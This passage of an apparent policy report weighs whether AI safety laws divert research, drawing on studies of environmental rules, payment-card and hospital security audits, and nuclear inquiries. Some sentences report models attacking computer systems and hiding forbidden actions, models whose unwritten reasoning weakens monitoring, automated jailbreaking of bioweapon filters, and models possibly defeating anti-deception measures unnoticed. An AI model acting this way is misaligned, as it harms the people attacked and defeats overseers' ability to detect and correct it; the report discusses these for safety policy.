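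The same critic guessed that about 60 percent of the field's people and money outside the AI companies had gone into plans for testing models and persuading developers to make commitments based on the results. Another participant thought this was an overestimate. No one offered a count, so the figure is unreliable. The shift both described began around 2023, when the commitments were voluntary, so at least some people moved into evaluation before the laws that might now be blamed for the move.

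Figures from other industries indicate how much compliance can cost. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. The burden can be far heavier in banking. HSBC reportedly spent $750 million to $800 million a year complying with rules against financial crime, equal to a quarter of the operating budget for its American business.

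Even average spending on regulation could greatly affect a safety team. Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 employees on similar pay, 100 of whom work on safety. If it spends the average 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulation, that is equivalent to 67 full-time people. The company would barely notice the work if it were spread across the legal, finance and engineering departments. If it all fell to the safety team, only 33 people would be left for everything else. We can therefore learn little about displacement from the total cost of a rule unless we also know which department does the work.

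### Why interpretability researchers changed course

Safety researchers have been moving towards work that produces results sooner. The clearest recent case has causes other than regulation, although one would expect the same shift if regulation were displacing long-term research.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how they work. It tried to break a model down into parts that people could interpret and describe how those parts interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

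One reason is that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely. Another is that models may be getting harder to supervise by reading what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. This makes tools that look inside the model more urgent. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has put a lot of work into finding out why.

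Regulation could still have played some part. Lindsey mentions a growing need to explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public, and officials are also interested in such explanations. By October the European Commission was asking Anthropic about its models' break-ins, but the team had already been changing direction for months.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar turn earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven colleagues published on 1 December 2025, describes a move over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI go well. California's law was not yet in force, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce the European rules. Two teams at rival companies reached the same conclusion within about a year, and the state of the science is a better explanation for that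 than a filing deadline. Because the change was already under way, the number of researchers who have left long-term interpretability since 2025 is not good evidence that the new laws caused them to leave.

Short-term work isn't necessarily compliance work. For example, researchers have no agreed method for finding out why a model hacked a stranger's computer, so those who try are doing open-ended research, though with less time to do it.

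### If AI does the paperwork

The cost of compliance may fall. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate over how much to regulate AI, agree that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own. An AI agent could run standard safety tests, compile the results, file the report, watch for incidents and track changes in the law.

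Some costs would remain, because agents can't guard a data centre and some tests need people to attack the model. Agents also can't shorten a legally required delay or reduce its cost, such as a six-month wait before a developer can distribute a model's weights.

Still, AI could save a lot of staff time. In the earlier staffing example, the rule left only 50 of 100 safety staff doing research. If AI took over four-fifths of the auditable work, ten people could handle the rest and 90 could do research, ten more than before the rule.

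A law may take effect before there are tools that make compliance cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could bring the cost of complying below a set level. Their example is a ban on the unauthorised export of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Companies currently rely heavily on human experts to find out whether a model can do this, and a small company may not be able to afford them. But a rule with a trigger protects nobody until the trigger is met, so it will come too late if models become dangerous before they become good at compliance work.

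Compliance work may also become less useful if AI agents do it. Anthropic's safeguards report was useful because people had to collect facts from across the company, and in doing so learned where its defences were weak. If an agent had written the same report overnight, the company could have published it without anyone learning anything. Thorough documents would also become even weaker evidence that a company is careful. Regulators might then ask for more of them, which would also take up people's time.

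But automation can also produce substantive safety work, as Anthropic's search for jailbreaks shows. The company built an automated system to attack the filters that guard against biological weapons, and compared it with the outsiders it had been paying to do the same. Across 24 comparisons, using eight test questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

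Anyone can check whether a jailbreak works, so an automated search for jailbreaks is hard to fake. A regulator who wants to avoid empty compliance could ask for such results instead of descriptions of a process. Results that are this easy to check are much harder to produce on whether a model has the aims its developers intended. When Anthropic recently repeated its check of training data against the constitution, it again found no problems. The data may be fine, or the check may miss its problems, and running the check with less effort won't show which is true.

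O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over parts of alignment and interpretability research as well. If it does, researchers' time may no longer be the limit on safety work. Required tests could then displace research by taking up computing power, even at a company whose staff do no compliance paperwork.

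## Statistical studies of regulation and research spending

Company insiders can describe how a rule changed their work, but they can't say what similar companies would have done without it. Economists have tried to estimate this for other kinds of regulation by comparing many firms over many years. The most useful studies cover pollution, carbon emissions, employment law and data protection, and none covers AI safety.

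### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that strict environmental rules could make a country's firms more innovative and so more competitive abroad. One of his examples was DuPont, which developed a less harmful substitute when governments phased out CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. Economists call the idea that well-designed regulation can spur innovation the *Porter hypothesis*, and Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, distinguished three versions of it.

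In the *narrow* version, only certain types of rule spur innovation, chiefly those that set a result and leave the method open. In the *weak* version, a rule will prompt some kinds of innovation because firms look for cheaper ways to comply, though they would still have made more money without the rule. In the *strong* version, firms routinely miss profitable ideas, and a new rule makes them look hard enough to find some that more than repay the cost of complying.

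Even if the weak version is true, compliance work could still displace safety research. If a developer assigns its six best researchers to making the required tests cheaper, it has innovated in response to regulation, but nobody is working on the research problem they left.

### More research but no more patents

Jaffe and Palmer followed 24 groups of American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991. They related each industry's spending on research to what it had spent on pollution control a year earlier:

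log(research) = 0.15 × log(pollution spending, previous year) + other terms

The other terms control for the industry's size, government research funding, permanent differences between industries, and changes that affected every industry in the same year. The coefficient of 0.15 means that when an industry's pollution spending rose by 10 percent, its research spending tended to be about 1.5 percent higher the next year.

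Leaving out the permanent differences between industries reverses the result. Industries that spend heavily on pollution control do less research than others, because high-tech industries tend to have lower pollution control costs. A simple comparison of AI companies could easily mislead in the opposite direction. The largest developers have the most compliance work and probably the most safety researchers, so compliance would appear to increase safety research even if it had no effect.

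Patents did not rise with pollution spending. Jaffe and Palmer suggest that the extra research may have been unproductive, or may have helped firms comply without yielding anything they could patent. They could not tell how much of it was an "expensive diversion" from other research. They also point out that researchers are scarce in the short run, so when one industry hires more, another may have fewer.

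The main weakness is the use of pollution spending to measure regulation, because an inefficient firm may spend more than an efficient one under the same rule. The 0.15 figure is also an average of very different industries. About a third showed a clear increase in research however the two economists measured past spending, and one, fabricated metals, showed a clear decrease.

### Investment at paper mills

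The strongest evidence of crowding out is about investment in buildings and machinery, not research. *Environmental Regulation, Investment Timing, and Technology Choice* (Gray and Shadbegian, 1997) examined annual investment at 116 American paper mills. Mills that invested more in pollution control invested less in production, by about $1 million for each extra $1 million spent on pollution equipment. The staffing example also shows a one-for-one trade-off if the company hires nobody.

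A study of a single year could have missed this trade-off, which appears over a longer period. Shutting a mill for renovation is expensive, so owners tend to install both kinds of equipment at once, and spending on the two often rises together. An AI developer might likewise expand its whole safety team in the year a law takes effect and cut back on research later.

In the 1998 published version, Gray and Shadbegian attribute part of the effect to firms moving investment to plants with less strict requirements, so the firm as a whole lost less investment than the mill did. Regulation also may not have caused the rest. An owner who expects to close an old mill may buy only the pollution equipment the law requires, in which case the mill's poor prospects explain the missing investment.

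*Plant Vintage, Technology, and Environmental Regulation*, which uses data on 116 paper mills from 1979 to 1990, also provides some evidence against the strong Porter hypothesis. At mills that make their own pulp, an increase of one standard deviation (roughly the typical gap between a mill and the average) in pollution costs was associated with 5.4 percent lower productivity. Productivity figures leave out the value of cleaner air and water, so the rules may still have been worthwhile, but they don't seem to have paid for themselves at the mill.

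### How the carbon market study separates cause from coincidence

In 2005 the European Union launched a carbon market covering more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants. Each plant had to hand in enough permits every year to cover its emissions. Firms could trade the permits, so cutting emissions saved them money. In *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (2016), Calel and Dechezleprêtre investigated whether the scheme led firms to invent more low-carbon technology.

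Low-carbon inventions rose from 2 to 4 percent of filings at the European Patent Office within a few years of the launch. But oil prices had also risen sharply, and expensive oil encourages many of the same inventions.

Comparing covered firms with all other firms controls for the oil price, which both groups faced. Between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009, low-carbon filings rose by 125 percent at covered firms and 65 percent elsewhere, a gap of about 585 patents. But covered firms made up only about one firm in 5,500 and filed about one in twelve low-carbon patents, so they were already unusual, and their filings might have grown faster even without the regulation.

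Researchers could get round this because the scheme, to keep administrative costs down, covered only large plants, whatever the size of the firm that owned them. A glassworks, for example, needed permits only if it could melt more than 20 tonnes a day. Two glassmakers could therefore have similar sales and research records, yet only the one with the slightly bigger furnace would fall under the scheme. Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched 3,428 covered firms with 4,373 uncovered ones in the same countries and industries, with similar sales, ages and past patents. Before 2005, the two groups had filed low-carbon patents at about the same rate.

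They then compared the changes in each group:

effect = (covered firm after − covered firm before) − (matched firm after − matched firm before)

If a glassmaker covered by the scheme went from one low-carbon patent to four while its uncovered match went from one to two, the estimated effect would be two patents. Subtracting each firm's earlier count from its later one removes anything permanent about the firm. Subtracting the match's change from the glassmaker's removes anything that happened to both firms, such as higher oil prices. The remainder is the effect of the scheme, as long as nothing else happened to the covered firms alone.

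The matched covered firms filed 316 low-carbon patents in the five years after the launch. Calel and Dechezleprêtre estimate that the firms would have filed 232 without the scheme, so it raised the number by 36.2 percent, with a margin of error from 20 to 69 percent. The same firms' other patents rose by 1.9 percent. By this measure, the scheme increased research on the regulated problem without crowding out other research.

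The result held up in most robustness checks. The matched firms had similar numbers of employees, even though the matching did not use employment. Rerunning the analysis as if the scheme had started in 2003 showed no significant effect. An unmeasured difference between the firms could cast serious doubt on the finding only if it predicted both which firm in a pair the scheme covered and which firm's low-carbon patenting grew more, each with more than 71% accuracy.

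In one check, they matched the covered firms with American ones and estimated one patent fewer per firm, with a range from about two fewer to one more. They say this does not differ significantly from the main result, but it does not support a positive effect.

The scheme also had little effect on total low-carbon patenting in Europe. Extending the estimate to all 5,568 covered firms in the data gives 183 extra patents, less than a third of the number from the simple comparison and about 2 percent of the rise in low-carbon patenting. Firms that had previously filed patents jointly with covered firms, and so were likely to trade technology with them, showed no clear response.

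### French firms that stop short of 50 employees

A rule can also reduce innovation by making firms reluctant to grow. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to patent, but the share that patented dipped among firms with just under 50 employees. Successful inventions make firms grow, which gives a firm with 48 employees a reason to avoid them.

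Firms just below the threshold might differ from others in ways unrelated to regulation, so the three economists also looked at how firms responded when export demand rose for reasons outside their control. If China starts importing more cars, for instance, a French firm that already sells cars there has more to gain from innovation. Exporters generally patented more after such increases in demand, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

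Aghion and colleagues estimate, from how steeply patenting rises with firm size on either side of the line, that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. The 5.7 percent figure is much less certain than the dip because it comes from a model of how firms grow. Changing one assumption about how quickly the returns to research diminish produces estimates from 2.9 to 9.2 percent.

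The decline was almost entirely in minor inventions and was barely visible among the tenth of patents that later inventors cited most. The paper suggests that a firm that is going to cross the regulatory threshold anyway would rather do so with a major invention.

A smaller AI developer might likewise be tempted to stop growing before it reaches California's revenue threshold. The leading developers are far past it, and the French result is weak evidence of how they divide their research.

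### Data protection and less ambitious products

*The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) is the study most closely related to the worry that compliance work will displace AI safety research. It examines the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which since May 2018 has required firms to protect personal data, keep records of how they use it and delete it on request. The study uses surveys of 6,190 German firms from 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said data protection rules had helped or hindered their innovation with similar firms whose managers reported no effect.

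The share of sales from new products did not change significantly, but within it, products new only to the firm gained 1.8 percentage points, while products new to the whole market lost 0.9. That is a large loss for products that brought in only about 2 percent of the affected firms' sales. Blind and colleagues think firms had to reorganise their data to comply and learned from this how to improve existing products, but had less money and time left for entirely new ones.

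If they are right, this is the kind of displacement that critics of AI regulation fear, with compliance work producing modest improvements at the expense of more ambitious projects. But the evidence is weaker than in the carbon study. The researchers could see what firms sold, but not what their staff worked on. They also relied on managers to judge whether the rules had affected their firm, in a survey carried out after the GDPR took effect. A manager whose most ambitious product had just failed might well blame the new law.

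The estimated fall in market-first products is also fragile. Blind and colleagues found no significant fall in either measure when they looked separately at whether firms launched any such products and how much the launched ones sold. In the main analysis, the fall was concentrated in young firms and those with fewer than 20 employees. Firms with 100 or more employees showed no sign of it, and the largest AI developers are far bigger than that.

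### When the amount of research changes

| Study | Effect on the total | Effect on the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Palmer | Research spending up slightly, patents unchanged | Not measured |
| Gray and Shadbegian | Little or no sign that stricter states had less investment | Less for production, more for pollution control |
| Calel and Dechezleprêtre | Patents up at covered firms | Strongly towards low-carbon technology |
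| Aghion and colleagues | Innovation down (5.7 percent in their model) | Away from minor inventions |
| Blind and colleagues | No significant change in sales of new products | Towards products new only to the firm |

Regulation changed the mix of research in every study that measured it, but total research rose in some studies, fell in others and did not change in the rest. The carbon market probably added research because a firm that found a cheaper way to cut emissions kept the savings. Calel and Dechezleprêtre mention that profits from free permits could also have made it easier for firms to fund projects they had previously set aside. AI safety laws give developers no such profits, and a company that makes progress on a deep alignment problem must still file the same reports.

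Putting a price on pollution doesn't always lead to research. In 1995 the United States replaced its older rules on sulphur dioxide from power plants with tradable permits, and patents for controlling the gas fell steeply, according to work cited by Calel and Dechezleprêtre. Power companies could often meet the limits by burning coal with less sulphur. Fuel switching probably accounted for most of the early emission cuts in Europe as well. Firms have little reason to pay for research when they know a cheaper way to comply, and they can meet many duties in the AI laws more cheaply with a well-written document.

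Regulation does not consistently make research more cautious, and its effect appears to depend more on the details of a rule than on the amount of regulation. The GDPR seems to have favoured minor improvements, whereas the French employment rules discouraged them. Aghion and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of multinational firms across countries found the reverse of their own result, with strict job protection reducing radical inventions but not affecting minor ones.

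Reviews of the wider literature are also cautious. Blind and colleagues cite a 2013 review by Ambec and colleagues, which supports the view that environmental rules push firms to innovate, at least in the long run. They also cite Blind's broader 2016 review, which found that regulation has mixed effects on innovation. The weak Porter hypothesis has held up fairly well for environmental rules. The strong version has less support, since several studies that Jaffe and Palmer cite found that such rules slowed productivity growth.

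### Why nobody can repeat these studies on AI developers

Calel and Dechezleprêtre began with thousands of covered firms and excluded 2,140 of them for lack of data or a suitable match. Only a handful of companies train models large enough to fall under the heaviest AI duties, and smaller companies are poor matches for them because they lack the ability to train such models. Comparing American developers with European ones wouldn't help either, since the EU's law also covers American companies that offer their models in the EU.

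Suppose someone did find three covered developers and three uncovered ones that were otherwise alike. If the six were ranked by how much they cut research, the strongest evidence of an effect would be all three covered developers cutting more than any uncovered one. Even if the law had no effect, chance would produce that ranking one time in twenty.

Safety research is also hard to measure. Patents are an imperfect record of invention even in engineering, because firms keep some inventions secret and can't patent others. Most frontier AI safety work isn't patented. It appears in papers, blog posts and model reports, or is never published. A count of AI patents would mostly measure commercial inventions, and it could rise while safety research shrank.

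The carbon study's most encouraging result, that patents for all other technologies did not fall, also does not show whether firms would keep doing safety research. Firms generally had commercial reasons to keep working on those technologies. Open-ended safety research may never earn anything, so a manager who is short of people has less reason to protect it.

A closer parallel would be crowding out *within* low-carbon research, such as engineers giving up work on a new kind of battery to make an existing boiler slightly more efficient. Calel and Dechezleprêtre say their method can't give informative estimates for individual low-carbon technologies because each firm files too few patents in any one of them. They did find that the quality of covered firms' patents, judged by later citations and the number of countries where firms filed them, had not changed relative to other firms'. This finding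 is mildly reassuring, but it applies only to carbon regulation.

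## Security rules and actual breaches

Unlike the strictest AI laws, written security standards apply to thousands of American hospitals and far more shops. Breaches at these organisations often become public, so researchers can check whether those that pass audits are any safer, which they can't yet do for AI. If they are, compliance work may be worth the loss of some safety research.

### How the payment card standard works

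Five card companies, including Visa and MasterCard, run a council that publishes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Its 12 requirements include protecting stored card details, restricting access to them and testing systems for weaknesses. American federal law doesn't require compliance, but a shop needs an account with a bank to take cards, and the bank asks for proof that the shop complies. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) describes how shops supplied that proof in 2019.

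The shop first answers a questionnaire about its own security. The fullest version has 340 questions, and 271 of them concern company policies or software features that no outside scan can check. A scanning company then probes the shop's website. The shop must fix any flaw it finds that scores at least 4 out of 10 on a common severity scale before the company may issue a certificate. The shop repeats both steps every quarter. Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year must also let an assessor inspect their systems on site and interview their staff. Most online shops are far smaller, so their banks rely on the scan and the shop's answers.

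### A shop with 35 flaws

To find out what a certificate is worth, Rahaman and colleagues built an imitation online shop with 35 security flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those. The researchers used six scanning services, four of them on the council's approved list. For each service, they fixed only what it insisted on and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

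| Service (list price) | On the approved list? | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 a year, and another at $495 using the same scanner | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a site that sent customers' login details unencrypted. All six also noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, but only two required the researchers to close it off. None found the flaw that let an attacker type database commands into the login form, though they sent the site between 24,000 and 147,000 requests while looking for such flaws.

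Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real shops and found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have denied them a certificate. The most common such flaw, on 63 percent of the sites, was a less serious one, loading scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had tampered with them. More serious flaws were rarer. 14 percent of the sites let sensitive information travel unencrypted, and 5 percent left their database port visible from the internet. The researchers assumed that these shops had passed their scans, which is likely, but they couldn't confirm it.

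Neither test compares certified shops with uncertified ones, so the standard may still have improved security a good deal. But a certificate is poor evidence that a shop meets the standard, partly because strict scanning companies may lose customers to lenient ones. To counter this, the council tests scanning companies on flawed sites of its own, which it keeps changing so that the companies can't learn the flaws in advance. Illinois will require AI developers to have auditors, who will also depend on the firms they audit for their fees, and nobody yet has a comparable way to test those auditors.

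### Following a standard to the letter

A standard can also fail when everyone obeys it. For *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), six security researchers divided up a line-by-line reading of three American standards: the card standard, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax records, and one of the rulebooks for the electricity grid. They looked for weaknesses that would remain under perfect compliance and found 148, with 81 in the tax rules, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the grid rules. Four experts who work with these standards reviewed 49 of the weaknesses, a sample weighted towards the serious ones. They confirmed 36, thought another 10 could plausibly occur somewhere and rejected three.

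Some of the problems were omissions. The tax rules included instructions for technicians on restoring a backup after an attack, but no instruction to check first whether the attacker had infected the backup too. Other problems came from outdated rules, such as a requirement to keep changing passwords, which encourages people to write them down.

Some security rules gave organisations a reason not to look for problems. In two places, the card standard had assessors inspect a security measure only if the firm had chosen to adopt it, so a firm without the measure couldn't fail that check. The expert on the grid rules described a similar problem on a larger scale. The regulator can fine an electricity company up to $1 million a day, even for violations the company finds and reports itself, so a company that investigates more than it has to may be fined for what it finds. AI researchers may feel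 the same pressure not to confirm a danger.

Stevens and colleagues didn't measure how often these weaknesses led to a breach, or what the organisations would have done without a standard. Officials in New York City, two of whom served as experts on the tax rules, already had extra defences that dealt with several of the problems. An organisation that treats the standard as its whole security plan would lack those defences.

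The study also contains some rare figures on staff time. The New York officials' compliance team, with several technicians, spent about four months preparing for one audit of tax data. Another participating organisation had a tenth of its workforce working only on compliance. A card assessor said that firms typically put one or two people on preparation full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection, largely to finish repairs they had been putting off. These figures are recollections from a few people. In the assessor's example, the deadline took staff from other work but also got the repairs done.

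### Target, certified in September and breached in November

Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with the card standard in September 2013. In November attackers broke in using login credentials stolen from a contractor that serviced Target's heating and refrigeration, and took the details of 40 million payment cards. Rahaman and colleagues blame the loss on insecure practices inside Target's own network.

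Several explanations fit those dates. The assessor may have missed a violation, in which case stricter auditing would have helped. Target's defences may have slipped in the two months after the audit, in which case only more frequent checks would have caught the problem. Stevens and colleagues note that many organisations tidy up before an audit and neglect maintenance until the next one. Or Target may have complied throughout with a standard that left the attackers' route open. Even the 2016 version of the standard protected only the part of a network that held card data, so a firm could pass with no defences in adjacent systems. After Stevens and colleagues pointed this out, they learned that the next version would cover the whole network.

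The case proves that a certified firm can suffer a disastrous breach. We can't estimate from it how often certification works, because nobody has a list of the certified retailers that the same criminals tried and failed to rob.

### What compliance did for hospitals

American law has long required hospitals to protect patient records, and an industry database lists the security technologies each hospital uses.

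The most relevant result for AI developers comes from Kwon and Johnson (2013), who examined 243 hospitals in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, using a model that let compliance and breaches affect each other. Compliance significantly improved actual security at hospitals whose security operations were immature, but made no difference at mature ones. If the same is true of AI companies, required work would do the most good at a developer that had neglected safety and the least at one with a strong safety team, which also has the most research to lose. But a mature hospital has well-tested procedures for known threats. No AI developer has comparable procedures for making sure a model has the aims its developers intended, so the comparison may hold only for more routine work.

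Certification had mixed effects that changed over time. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) uses the same kind of matched comparison as the carbon market study to examine hospitals that formally declared they had met the first stage of a federal standard for electronic records. The certified hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose in the short term and fell later. Deliberate breaches by staff showed no link with certification. The scheme would have seemed harmful to anyone who looked only at accidental breaches in the first year, which is a reason to wait before judging AI laws that have been in force for less than a year.

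Hospitals' motives for spending on security also seem to matter. Johnson explained in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* that, over five years, 2,386 hospitals had lower failure rates when they invested in security before a breach than when they invested in response to one. The underlying paper, *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014), reports that outside pressure reduced the benefit of investing early, and concludes that voluntary investments do more good than involuntary ones. This partly supports the critics of regulation, but a hospital that invests early without being told to may also be better managed in other ways, and an involuntary investment may still be much better than none.

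Some rules seem to have strengthened security work that was already under way. *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure*, a study by Sunil Wattal and colleagues, followed more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015, some of which joined networks for exchanging patient records. According to Wattal, joining cut the likelihood of a breach by 35 percent and led hospitals to adopt more security software. The reduction was larger in states with security laws for these networks.

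### Security for show

Hospitals that buy more security technology don't reliably suffer fewer breaches. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, think this is because some hospitals buy it for show. Adoption of a practice is *symbolic* when an organisation does it mainly to look responsible, and *substantive* when the organisation builds the practice into its daily work.

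Angst and colleagues studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They counted how many of ten security technologies, such as firewalls and fingerprint scanners, each hospital used. Nobody had recorded which hospitals were adopting symbolically, so they used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over the years. In one group, having more security technology went with a growing risk of a breach, while the other group's risk showed no significant trend. The researchers labelled the group with the growing risk symbolic. By 2013, the model put that group's chance of a breach 38 percentage points above the other's.

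That gap can't count as evidence that symbolic adoption causes breaches, because the breaches defined the groups. Better support comes from seven predictions about which hospitals would fall into the symbolic group. As six of them predicted, these hospitals tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, religious, slower to adopt new technology and part of smaller chains. Contrary to the seventh, teaching hospitals were more often substantive. But a small, old hospital may have weak security because it is short of money, even if everyone there takes security seriously. The high-risk group was also probably a small minority, since only about 2 percent of hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013. The data also count a breach at a hospital chain as a breach at every hospital in it.

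The idea is still useful for AI, though the test of it is weak, because a regulator who only counts safety frameworks can't tell which developers use theirs to decide on releases.

### When a law rewards one remedy

Most American states require organisations that lose customers' data to notify those customers. Some waive this requirement if the data were encrypted, even if the thief also has the key. This gives hospitals in those states an extra reason to install encryption. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) used this difference between states to estimate how encryption affects data loss.

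Miller and Tucker found no fall in publicised data losses, and losses from insider fraud and missing equipment rose. They suggest that staff take less care of laptops they believe are encrypted, and that hospitals give less attention to who can open the files. In 2006, for example, a thief stole a laptop containing the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car in Detroit. The records were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

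The result is less damning because it counts a lost laptop as a loss even if the thief can't read the files, and losing unreadable files does patients much less harm. The rule is still a good example of how rewarding one visible remedy can draw attention away from routine security work. A waiver that also required the hospital to keep the encryption key safe would have been harder to check but probably more useful.

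The notification laws leave firms free to choose their defences. Their measured effect on identity theft is modest. Miller and Tucker cite a 2008 paper by Sasha Romanosky and others that found only weak effects, and the version published in 2011 found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent on average. In 2009 Congress added a duty to report any health data breach affecting more than 500 patients. These duties took staff time, but they also helped research, because much of what researchers know about breaches comes from public reports.

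### Who gets certified, and who notices a breach

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on access, and protection against malware. The government has advertised that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. If the scheme caused even half of that reduction, it would be one of the most effective rules in this field. But organisations that apply for a certificate probably have careful managers already and would have made fewer claims even without it. The bias can also run the other way, since a firm may seek certification because it holds valuable data or has just had a breach. Either way, simply comparing certified and uncertified firms misstates the scheme's effect.

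A second bias arises because a firm can report only the breaches it notices. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that one breach in ten comes to light. Suppose a hospital suffers ten break-ins a year and notices two. It then buys better monitoring, which cuts the break-ins to five and catches four of them. Its security has improved, but its public record shows twice as many breaches as before. This may partly explain why Angst and colleagues found more breaches at hospitals with more security technology, though they suspect that such hospitals also attract attackers.

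The incident summaries that California will publish from 2027 will also be hard to interpret, because a developer that watches its AI agents closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. If officials treat a high count as a sign of carelessness, they will give developers a reason to watch less.

### Known attacks and known remedies

Attacks that use AI provide the best recent argument for checklists. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in hacking by people with AI tools, according to CyberScoop. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. The agency promotes such practice, and it may not have seen the cleverest attacks. Even so, a firm that spent the autumn on basic precautions would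 have been better protected than one that neglected them to study exotic threats.

Checklists work here because criminals try the same few methods on thousands of targets, the defences are known, and an outsider can check that they are in place. They work less well when the weakness is specific to one system. For instance, the card scanners could usually spot an out-of-date security certificate, but they missed most flaws in how the shop's own software handled passwords and customers' input.

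Parts of AI safety resemble the easier cases, because developers know how to restrict access to a model's weights, install security updates and confirm that a test environment has no connection to the internet. A checklist might even correct a bias towards grander projects, like the one Karnofsky worried about at Anthropic. It would take hours away from research, but those hours would help protect against attacks that are certain to come.

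No comparable list exists for ensuring that a highly capable model has the aims its developers intended. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi describes hopes that standards from NIST, the American standards agency, could give software companies a simple way to meet their legal duties. The White House also assigned NIST to develop guidelines for making AI safer. But an agency can only standardize methods that somebody has found. If it standardizes the best ones available, companies may spend years proving that they have used them, much as shops undergo quarterly scans that can pass a site with an open database.

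Security standards also improve because attackers keep testing them. Attackers will probably get past a useless control at a large retailer within a few years, and the card council can then revise its standard. A safety measure meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers might not face a real test until the model is capable enough to defeat it, and the developers might not notice if the model defeats it.

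## What accident inquiries found in nuclear power and offshore drilling

Nuclear reactors and oil rigs can run for years before anything tests their disaster defences. When those defences fail, governments often order an inquiry that can demand records and question witnesses. Several inquiries have concluded that people busy satisfying safety rules had stopped looking for dangers the rules didn't cover. An organisation has a *compliance culture* if it habitually treats satisfying a rule as proof of safety, and a *safety culture* if it habitually looks for hazards whether or not a rule covers them.

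### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure in its cooling system. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators didn't realise this, because a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency pumps started replacing the water, but the operators had learned in training to worry about overfilling the system. A gauge seemed to show that it was overfilling, so they cut the flow. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

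The commission that President Carter appointed under John Kemeny wrote in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that regulations as voluminous and complex as those then in force could become "a negative factor in nuclear safety". Power companies, their suppliers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) all put immense effort into ensuring that plants complied, and came to equate compliance with safety.

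The commission also criticised what the rules covered. Regulators had focused on the rupture of a large cooling pipe, which drains a reactor so fast that only automatic equipment can respond. They assumed that a plant that could survive the largest break could also survive smaller ones. But a small leak develops over hours, which gives operators time to save the reactor or make the accident much worse. Because the rules were written around the large break, they dealt mainly with equipment and very little with operators. The company that ran the plant had trained its operators as the NRC required, but the commission found those requirements "shallow", according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*.

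The Kemeny Commission found that valves of this kind had stuck open nine times before at plants built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and that the company had not told its customers. One of these plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had an incident in September 1977 that resembled the start of the Three Mile Island accident. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody acted on the warning in the 13 months before the accident.

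### How the large pipe break steered research

To get a licence, an owner had to show that the reactor could survive a fixed set of imagined accidents, called design basis accidents, even if one piece of safety equipment also failed. The large pipe break was the most demanding of these, and the NRC paid for a great deal of research to find out whether emergency cooling would work in one.

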